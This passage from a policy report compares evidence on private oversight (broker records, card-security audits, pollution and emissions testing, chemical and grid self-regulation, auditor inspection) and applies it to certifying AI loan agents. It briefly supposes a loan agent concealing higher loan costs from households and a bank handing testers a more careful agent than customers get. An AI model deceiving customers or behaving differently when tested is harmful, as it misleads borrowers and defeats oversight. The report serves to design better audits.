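FINRA has one unusually good source of data on conduct, its public database BrokerCheck, which lists each broker's employment history, customer disputes, regulatory actions and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million people who worked in the industry between 2005 and 2015. The paper counted as misconduct only the more serious entries, such as settled customer disputes, regulatory sanctions and criminal convictions.

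About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

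A firm may settle with a customer just to avoid the cost of a dispute, so the 7% probably includes a few advisers who did nothing wrong. Such settlements are unlikely to explain why past entries predict new ones so well, or why the rates differ so much between firms. The 7% also leaves out misconduct that customers never noticed, which biases the figure downward.

The study shows that publishing a record does not by itself drive repeat offenders out of an industry. Some firms apparently accept a bad record to get an adviser who brings in business, and some customers never check the record. In Egan, Matvos and Seru's data, misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents. A household choosing a loan agent from an app store would be in a similar position to those customers.

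FINRA also let brokers ask an arbitrator to delete customer complaints from the database, a process called expungement. Often the customer had already settled and had no reason to attend the hearing, so the arbitrator heard only the broker's side. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) matches expungement requests from 2007 to 2016 to brokers' later records. Arbitrators granted most of the requests they decided. Brokers who had obtained a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

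If arbitrators had deleted only false complaints, brokers with deletions should have later committed misconduct at about the same rate as other brokers. The comparison shows that arbitrators removed information that would have helped customers predict later misconduct, though not that deletion caused it. Because of the deletions, studies based on the public database, including that of Egan, Matvos and Seru, understate how many brokers had attracted complaints.

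FINRA tightened the expungement process in October 2023 with the SEC's approval. Many requests now go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must agree unanimously, and state regulators can take part. As with the NASD, the system corrected itself slowly, and critics had complained about expungement for well over a decade before the change.

Brokers can also leave FINRA's oversight and keep working in finance. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, linked FINRA's records to those of other regulators, including the state agencies that license insurance agents. Many people who left the brokerage industry continued to advise customers under another regulator, and those with a record of misconduct were more likely to commit further misconduct. Someone FINRA has barred from selling shares may still be able to sell a retired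 customer an annuity, an insurance product that pays a regular income.

AI agents could make both problems worse. A provider whose agent had a bad record could release nearly the same software under a new name, much more easily than a broker could change identity. The provider could also stop selling to brokerages and sell to insurers or unregulated apps instead. A register would need to track the company, the people who run it and the underlying model, as well as the product name. It would also need to cover several industries, and no SRO described so far has the power to do that alone.

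### Card security between assessments

The card networks enforce a narrower standard than FINRA does, and they have had some success getting firms to certify compliance. In 2006, Visa offered rewards to merchants' banks and threatened them with monthly fines of $5,000 to $25,000 for each large merchant that missed the deadline. By the end of 2007, Visa reported that 77% of its largest US merchants had shown that they complied with PCI DSS, the industry's data-security standard, up from a small minority in early 2006.

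Staying compliant has been much harder. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses firms against the standard, has published figures on how many firms met every requirement when assessors visited between yearly certifications.

| Year | Share of firms fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 11% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55% |
| 2018 | 37% |
| 2019 | 28% |
| 2020 | 43% |
| 2023 | 14% |

These samples of merchants are not random, and the mix of firms changes from year to year, so a rise or fall of ten points may mean little. Verizon also sells compliance services, so it has an interest in reporting a problem. Still, in most of these years a majority of the firms had let some part of their compliance lapse.

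Full compliance is also a demanding measure, because a standard like this contains hundreds of separate controls and missing one counts as failure. If a firm had to maintain 250 controls, and each was in place 99.5% of the time independently of the others, all 250 would be in place only about 29% of the time. The rate of full compliance can therefore be low even when firms maintain nearly every control. Whether those firms are safe depends on which control is missing, since one gap can be enough for an attacker.

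A yearly certificate for an AI agent would face the same arithmetic, on top of the changes that suppliers make to its model.

### Heartland, Target and the certificate that lapses

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, passed its PCI assessment in April 2008, after intruders had already got into its systems. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had been collecting card data from its network. US prosecutors later charged a hacker with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and a few other companies. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, publicly blamed the assessors for giving the company false assurance.

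Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and put it back in May, after a new assessment. Heartland could keep processing payments in the meantime. It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle claims by Visa card issuers and about $41 million to settle claims by Mastercard issuers. The networks imposed a substantial cost on Heartland but did not cut off a processor that served many merchants. NPCI similarly hesitated to enforce its market-share cap on payment apps.

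Target, the US retailer, was certified in September 2013. Intruders entered its network that autumn with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and between late November and mid-December they took the details of about 40 million cards. Target later settled with Visa's card issuers for up to $67 million and with Mastercard's for about $39 million. Two banks also sued Trustwave, a security company that they believed had assessed Target, but dropped the case within days.

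The networks defended the standard by saying that these companies had stopped following it. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach, and Verizon later reported the same of the breaches its investigators had handled. This is some evidence that the controls work. If compliance made no difference, in a year when a fifth of all firms were compliant, about a fifth of the breached firms should have been compliant too.

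The evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators know something went wrong at a breached firm and examine it far more closely than an assessor does. With hundreds of controls to check, they will nearly always find one missing. They might well find one at a firm without a breach if they looked as hard. A fair test would send the same investigators to a random sample of breached and unbreached firms without telling them which were which.

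Anyone who certified AI agents could use the same defence. If an agent certified under Sahamati's current rules emptied a customer's account, Sahamati could truthfully reply that the certificate had lapsed with the last software update. Its certified agents would keep a perfect record that was worthless to customers. A certifier should therefore have to count every failure of an agent that customers reasonably believed was certified at the time, whatever an investigation later finds.

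The networks also changed the technology by shifting liability. From October 2015, they made US merchants without chip readers bear losses from certain counterfeit-card fraud that issuing banks had previously borne. Chips make stolen card numbers much less useful for producing fake cards, so this reduced the damage from a breach even where security remained poor. The precedent is encouraging for AI agents, because a network that shifted losses onto any merchant or bank accepting an agent without a signed mandate could get mandates adopted quickly without inspecting anyone.

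### Merchants who fought the penalties

Card networks penalise a merchant's bank, which passes the penalty on to the merchant, and some merchants have challenged these penalties in court. One was Cisero's, a family restaurant in Utah. Visa and Mastercard penalised its bank over a suspected breach, and the bank took about $10,000 from the restaurant's account and sued for the rest. The owners argued in 2011 that two forensic firms had found no evidence of stolen card data, and that the networks had never given the restaurant a real chance to contest the penalty.

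Genesco, a shoe and clothing retailer, had more to spend on lawyers. Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13.3 million after an intrusion in 2010, and the banks recovered the money from the retailer. In 2013 Genesco sued Visa directly, arguing that Visa had not followed its own rules and that the charges were unlawful penalties. The court let the case proceed, and the two companies settled.

Other cases have depended on the wording of a contract. The payment processor for Spec's, a Texas liquor store chain, withheld about $6.2 million to cover network charges. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the agreement did not make Spec's liable for those charges. In 2023 another appeals court required Landry's, a restaurant company, to pay about $20 million under a differently worded agreement.

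The courts therefore provide some check on private enforcers, but mainly for companies that can afford years of litigation. They also decide who pays under the contract, but seldom whether the network applied its security rules fairly. A brokerage's appeal to the SEC, by contrast, covers both the facts and the sanction. If card networks start penalising banks over badly behaved agents, small agent providers at the end of the contract chain could end up in the same position as Cisero's.

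A public authority has occasionally intervened on customers' behalf. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham in 2012 over three breaches that exposed more than 619,000 card accounts. Under the 2015 settlement, Wyndham must undergo yearly security audits and can use the card industry's standard for them. The FTC also required the auditor to certify its own independence and the audit to treat the networks of Wyndham's franchised hotels as untrusted, because intruders had reached the company's systems through such networks.

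The FTC took the industry's standard, corrected two weaknesses in how firms applied it, and made compliance a legal duty for one company. It did not need to write its own technical standard or train its own assessors. A financial regulator could do the same with an industry's certificate for AI agents. For instance, it could require a bank whose agent had harmed customers to pass the test again with an auditor the bank did not choose.

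## Experiments and field data on inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

Card merchants choose and pay their own security assessors, but the breaches at Heartland and Target cannot show whether this arrangement made the assessors lenient. Testing that requires running the same kind of audit under different terms and checking the auditors' findings. Four economists did this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

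### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured water and air pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

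On paper, the system was strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

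The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
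- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### False reports and emissions

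Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked plants in the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the plants, while the re-checks found only 19% in that band.

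The figures for all pollutants together follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The last row assumes that auditors did not invent violations.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement can't have come just from recruiting better auditors.

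About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. For one common measure of organic water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre; the average was 191 and the limit was 30. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

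The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

The regulator had the same powers over both groups of plants. Those powers probably explain why honest audits led plants to pollute less, though they did not make the ordinary audits honest.

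### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested all parts of the reform together, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee for themselves or share it with the plant. Re-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover their cost.

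Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the reform, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. This comparison was over time rather than randomised, so it assumes that nothing else changed at that moment. The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at one of their plants in the ordinary system became more accurate at others.

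The trial provides no separate estimate for random assignment or central payment, so anyone trying to reproduce the result would be wise to copy all four parts.

### Emissions tests in New York

Gujarat's ordinary system let plants choose among competing auditors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined how that kind of competition affects inspectors, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of these facilities were repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers.

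The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more than the test fee.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a facility's pass rate, after adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival's effect was about three times as large. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

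Garages choose where to open, so the study could not establish cause as firmly as the Gujarat trial did. But two comparisons make competition a convincing explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet, such as police cars, did not pass more vehicles when they had rivals nearby. And the effect appeared mainly in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

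New facilities reacted more strongly to rivals than established ones did. This is a concern for AI because many testing firms are young and need customers. The state could revoke a garage's licence, and did so 66 times in 2010 after nearly 7,000 overt and covert checks, but the threat did not eliminate leniency.

### Factory audits around the world

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a market where the inspector's client is often the buyer of the goods. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all the audits, checking working conditions against the codes of conduct that brands impose on their suppliers. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories should not distort the results.

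Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded about 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses found about one more violation, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also found more violations, though the gains tapered off. All-female teams recorded about 5% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Interviews with auditors suggested this was partly because the mostly female workforce spoke more openly to women. That advantage may not carry over to an audit of software logs.

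The study by Short and colleagues has no equivalent of the Gujarat re-checks, so a higher count could in principle reflect fussier auditors rather than more accurate ones. They also did not randomise who paid.

The 8% gap is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, possibly because buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. This gave a factory less opportunity to choose a lenient auditor, even when it paid the bill. The gap may also be smaller because a large auditing company has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy raised an auditor's price even in Gujarat's ordinary market, though clearly not by enough to make most reports accurate.

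### Conflicts of interest among AI auditors

AI auditing currently resembles Gujarat's ordinary system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically work on leading models when the developer invites or hires them. The developer also largely controls what they test and publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in how this market develops.

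Proposed safeguards mostly concern the auditor's other interests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) identifies acting as both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict. The New York garages had a similar conflict because they tested cars and also hoped to repair them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result, and that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit. These rules are sensible, but they would still let the company choose its auditor, so even an auditor paid a flat fee would have a reason to please the company in order to be rehired.

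Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, add a non-financial conflict. An auditor may use an AI system built on the same model as the agent it is checking, and the two systems may then share blind spots. If the loan agent wrongly treats a lower monthly payment as "cheaper", the auditor's system might well make the same mistake. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who appoints and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a regulator's appointee would get 0 if the auditor used the agent's own model.

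Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would catch, using assumed values instead of field data. An auditor with different technology and tamper-proof records would find about 86% of faults in the hardest category. They assume that an outside firm paid by the company it audits would report 90% of what it finds, which looks optimistic given the results of the Gujarat trial. If auditors reported violations at the rates in that trial, an auditor hired by the bank would find and report about 30% of these faults, and one assigned under the reformed system about 74%. This comparison is rough because some auditors in Gujarat failed to take measurements, not just to report them.

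None of these works measures how often AI auditors slant their findings, so the older studies of plants, garages and factories are better evidence on that point.

### A Gujarat-style test for the loan agent

Suppose 50 banks belong to an SRO and each offers a loan agent. The SRO accredits several testing firms, and a test costs 80,000. Each bank pays 100,000 a year into a common pool, for a total of 5 million. The SRO randomly assigns each bank a tester and pays 4 million for the 50 tests. It pays another 800,000 for different testers to repeat ten of them. The remaining 200,000 covers administration and bonuses for accuracy.

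The standard might allow an agent to conceal a higher total cost in at most 2% of its recommendations. The tester draws 500 past recommendations and recomputes the cost of each loan. Suppose 30 of them, or 6%, concealed a higher cost, as did the advice to the household that would unknowingly pay some 790 more. A tester hoping for the bank's business next year might report nine cases, or 1.8%, and pass the agent. Under the pool, that tester has no contract with the bank to protect, and there is a one-in-five chance that a second tester will find all 30.

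The SRO could also look for the pattern from Gujarat. If most agents scored between 1.5% and 2%, just inside the limit, it should suspect the testers of misreporting before it concludes that the banks complied.

Rotating testers is less promising on its own. Gujarat's ordinary system already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and their reports were still false. Returning auditors in the factory study missed little, while a new tester would need time to learn how the agent's instructions and tools fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year when auditors have much to learn about each client, which seems right for an agent.

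The SRO could also publish the results, though none of the three field studies tested this. Brokers' public records did not drive repeat offenders out of the brokerage industry, so publication is unlikely to replace re-checks. Publishing each tester's pass rate and re-check record could still make lenient testers easier to spot. Households would probably not read these figures, but journalists and rival banks might.

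The pool is also open to pressure from the banks, because in this example they fund the SRO and may help choose its board. No single bank could pick a friendly tester, but together the banks could press the SRO to accredit lenient firms or cut the number of re-checks. The Gujarat trial did not have this weakness because the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, and the plants had no say in either. The supervising agency could reduce the risk by making the random draw itself or commissioning the second tests.

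### Re-testing software that changes

A second inspector can repeat a measurement with the same probe in the same chimney, but smoke varies from day to day. Some checks on the loan agent are easier to repeat, because two testers who recompute the total cost of the same 500 stored loans should get identical answers.

Tests of the live agent are harder to repeat. Suppose it gives bad advice in 4% of conversations, and two honest testers each hold 100 conversations with it. One could easily find two bad answers and the other six, and that gap would not be evidence that either was dishonest. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat had the same problem, so the researchers averaged each auditor's errors over many readings. If one tester found 20 bad answers across ten agents and the second testers found 60 in the same number of conversations, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

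An update between the two tests could still explain the worse results in the second. If all ten agents ran on one developer's model, a single update could make them all worse. A fair re-check would require the old version of the model, with the same instructions and tools. The bank could store its own instructions, but only the developer could keep the old model running, and an SRO of banks might have no power to require that.

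Re-testing also has to catch substitution. Some New York garages could pass a high-polluting car by plugging the test equipment into a clean one of the same make and model. Inspectors in Atlanta used this trick to pass 1,400 vehicles in five months. A bank could likewise give the tester a more careful agent than the one its customers use. An unannounced second tester who signed up as an ordinary customer would have a good chance of noticing the switch.

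Any such scheme also depends on firms staying in it. A bank with a bad agent could resign from a voluntary SRO if it were assigned a strict tester. Gujarat's plants could not leave, but about three in ten still filed no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Some particularly dirty plants in the ordinary system seem to have been among those that did not file, so a public authority would need to pursue missing reports as well as read those it receives.

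## Industries compared with and without a statutory backstop

All the plants in the Gujarat trial faced the same regulator with the same powers, so the trial cannot show how much those powers mattered. Better evidence comes from industries where the law backing a private overseer changed over time or applied to some firms but not others.

A statutory backstop usually combines four measures that a legislature could enact separately: compulsory membership, government approval of the body's rules, government penalties, and government inspection of the body's inspectors. If an industry improves after getting all four at once, we cannot tell from its record alone which of them helped.

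### Responsible Care before outside certification

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had none of these features. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt the programme, but firms did not have to join. The six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

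*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting for their line of business than the firms that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme could have looked like a success to anyone who did not compare members with non-members.

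The evidence that members improved more slowly is fairly weak. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Firms that expected trouble cutting pollution may also have joined to get help, in which case the programme would not have caused their slow progress.

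Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this selection problem using the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey and so bring in a plant in Louisiana too. Nothing about the Louisiana plant itself would have led to its membership, so comparing it with a similar non-member is fairer.

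Applying this method to 3,278 plants, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% between 1988 and 2001. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back three to four years. The estimate would be too high if companies under pressure in one state moved dirty production to their plants in another.

King and Lenox suggest that membership might make firms worse because a shared code makes good and bad firms look alike, which relieves the bad ones of some outside pressure. DeMarzo and colleagues' theory predicts a similar effect from a self-regulatory organization's investigations.

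The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Another method put the figure at 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Voluntary codes may work better where firms already have their own strong reasons to follow them. An explosion injures a firm's own workers and destroys its equipment, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

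### What certification added

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other chemical companies checked whether a member had suitable management systems. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1998 a campaign group asked members' plants for information that the programme obliged them to share, and only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide it.

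The association made certification by independent, accredited auditors mandatory from 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results do not prove that certification had no effect.

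The auditors' task may explain much of this. They checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but had no standard for acceptable emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). A bank could pass a similar audit by showing that a committee reviews its AI loan agent every quarter, even if the agent gives poor advice.

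Laws and regulations also came to cover more of the activities in Responsible Care, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. By the time certification began, non-members therefore had to do most of the same things as members, so certification could make less difference.

King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on outside coercion or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. From 2005 Responsible Care had third-party checks, but still no public penalty for breaking its codes. Its disappointing results are consistent with the view that checks need to be backed by coercion, but they cannot confirm it, because nobody has tried Responsible Care with public penalties.

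### The power grid's voluntary rules

US electricity companies regulated themselves voluntarily for almost 40 years before the law made their rules binding. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, they formed the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for operating the interconnected grid and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. The companies had an unusually good reason to cooperate, because one company's failure can cut off its neighbours' customers.

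First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace what happened next. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC. In the 1990s the industry became more competitive, and two expert panels concluded that the rules had to be mandatory. NERC led the drafting of a law that borrowed heavily from the design of the SROs under the SEC. NERC's board approved the text in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

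On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost around $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. A key cause was the failure to control trees near transmission lines, according to *Enforcement Explained*, a page by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional enforcers. In 2004, NERC executive Nevius told the nuclear regulator in *Commission Briefing Slides/Exhibits* that compliance was still voluntary and urged Congress to make it mandatory.

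In August 2005, Congress required companies that own, operate or use the main grid to follow NERC's standards. The law used NERC's proposed text almost word for word. The standards take effect only if FERC approves them. NERC can fine violators, and FERC can review those fines or impose its own. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. FERC approved an initial set of 83 standards, which became enforceable in June 2007.

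### Penalties and oversight on the grid

The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day and is now about $1.29 million under NERC's guidelines. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and NERC had to document each one in detail, however minor. To clear the backlog, it filed 564 penalties against 140 companies in October 2009. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

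NERC had picked older and relatively minor cases for that filing, so the figures understate what a serious violation can cost. The same month, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout in February 2008.

NERC has since stopped treating every violation alike. Companies can correct minor violations without a penalty, and some may log these themselves. FERC accepted most of these changes but set limits. In 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing the minor violations that companies had logged themselves. In 2022 it rejected a plan to drop the minimum frequency of audits for the most important grid operators, along with other changes that would have hidden much of NERC's enforcement from FERC.

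The refusals are good evidence that requiring public approval of rules can keep oversight from being loosened. A private body asked for looser oversight more than once, and a public authority used its power to refuse. The refusals do not show that the extra audits and publications prevented any blackouts.

NERC delegates most of its audits to six regional bodies, and FERC requires NERC to audit those bodies in turn. FERC found in 2021 that NERC had failed to complete these audits of the regional bodies. The legal duty did not ensure that NERC completed them, but it gave FERC grounds to object.

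### What blackout records can show

Decades of voluntary rules do not appear to have made large US blackouts rarer. Their number did not fall between 1984 and 2006, according to *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009). *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008), a magazine article, reported about 12 a year that affected more than 50,000 people, and added that there was not yet evidence of any benefit from the new standards. But the data ended before those standards became enforceable, so they are weaker evidence about the new standards than about the voluntary rules.

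Detecting an improvement after 2007 is hard because large blackouts are rare. If enforcement cut them by a quarter, from 12 a year to nine, it would take at least five years of data to detect the fall with any confidence, because chance alone often moves a yearly count of 12 up or down by three or four. Blackouts as large as the one in 2003 are so rare that a few decades of data could not show whether the law had made them less likely.

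NERC (2025) reports that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe and that operators restore power faster. Its 2026 assessment again found measurable improvements, along with new risks that reduce the margin for error, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC has an interest in reporting progress, but outage figures are probably harder to distort than judgements about quality.

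Better equipment could account for some of the progress. Other changes have made the grid harder to run, which could hide any benefit the law has had. Utility Dive reports that large power plants are wearing out faster because operators switch them on and off more often, and that a fault in February 2025 led data centres to cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts at once.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the standards became binding across the continental United States at the same time. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, but they have separate grids with different problems. Researchers could learn more by counting only outages from trees growing into power lines, which one standard targets, and checking whether the decline began after the 2003 blackout or only after enforcement started in 2007.

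In 2014, FERC wrote that it was difficult to gauge how much NERC's streamlined handling of minor violations had directly helped reliability. Ten years later, it was still ordering NERC to develop better measures of its own performance.

### Auditors who reviewed one another

The energy trader Enron backed NERC's draft law in the 1990s. Its collapse in 2001 discredited self-regulation in another industry, the auditing of public companies.

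From 1977, the accounting profession ran a peer-review programme. Every three years, each participating firm chose and paid another accounting firm to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The largest firms reviewed one another. Reviewers generally left out audits that were already the subject of a lawsuit. The profession financed the board that supervised the programme, and in 2000 it refused to pay for special reviews that the SEC wanted. Around the start of 2002, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report.

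Peer review had some value. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that accounting firms gained clients after a clean report and lost them after a critical one, so clients evidently thought the reports were informative.

Congress largely replaced the system in July 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The SEC appoints the board's five members, approves its rules and budget, and can overturn its penalties.

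Only two of the PCAOB's five members may be accountants by training, and none may work for an accounting firm while serving, so it is much closer to a public agency than to an SRO. Its record shows what happened when a public inspector replaced a private one, which is a bigger change than giving legal backing to an existing industry body.

### Which auditors left, and which ones improved

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. Those that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by their peer reviews, inspection reports and compliance with PCAOB rules. Their former clients were then more likely to get a warning from the new auditor that the company might not survive.

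Responsible Care had attracted the dirtier firms, whereas the PCAOB seems to have driven out weaker auditors. Compulsory registration probably helped, since an auditor that wanted to avoid inspection had to give up its listed clients. But the 2002 law also made audits more demanding in other ways, and some small firms may have left because of the extra work.

The PCAOB has been able to inspect some foreign auditors but not others, which allows a cleaner test. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States and use auditors in their home countries. Those auditors must register with the PCAOB and follow its standards, but some governments, including China's and for a time Switzerland's, blocked its inspections. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

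The auditors open to inspection more often warned that clients might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began.

A hypothetical example shows why the earlier period matters. Suppose both groups of auditors warned 4% of their clients before inspections started, and afterwards the auditors subject to inspection warned 7% and the others 5%. Fear of another Enron could explain the one-point rise that both groups shared. Inspection would most likely explain the extra two points.

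Auditors in both groups had to register and follow the same publicly approved standards, so neither compulsory membership nor approval of the rules can explain the difference. The effect of penalties is harder to separate from that of inspections, because the PCAOB can rarely punish a bad audit that its inspectors have not seen. Countries that admitted inspectors may also have tightened their own supervision of auditors at about the same time.

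Another weakness is the measure of quality, since an auditor that warned about every client would never miss a bankruptcy, but its warnings would be useless. DeFond and Lennox (2017) used a more precise measure in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* and found that after inspectors criticised a firm's work on clients' financial controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts did contain errors.

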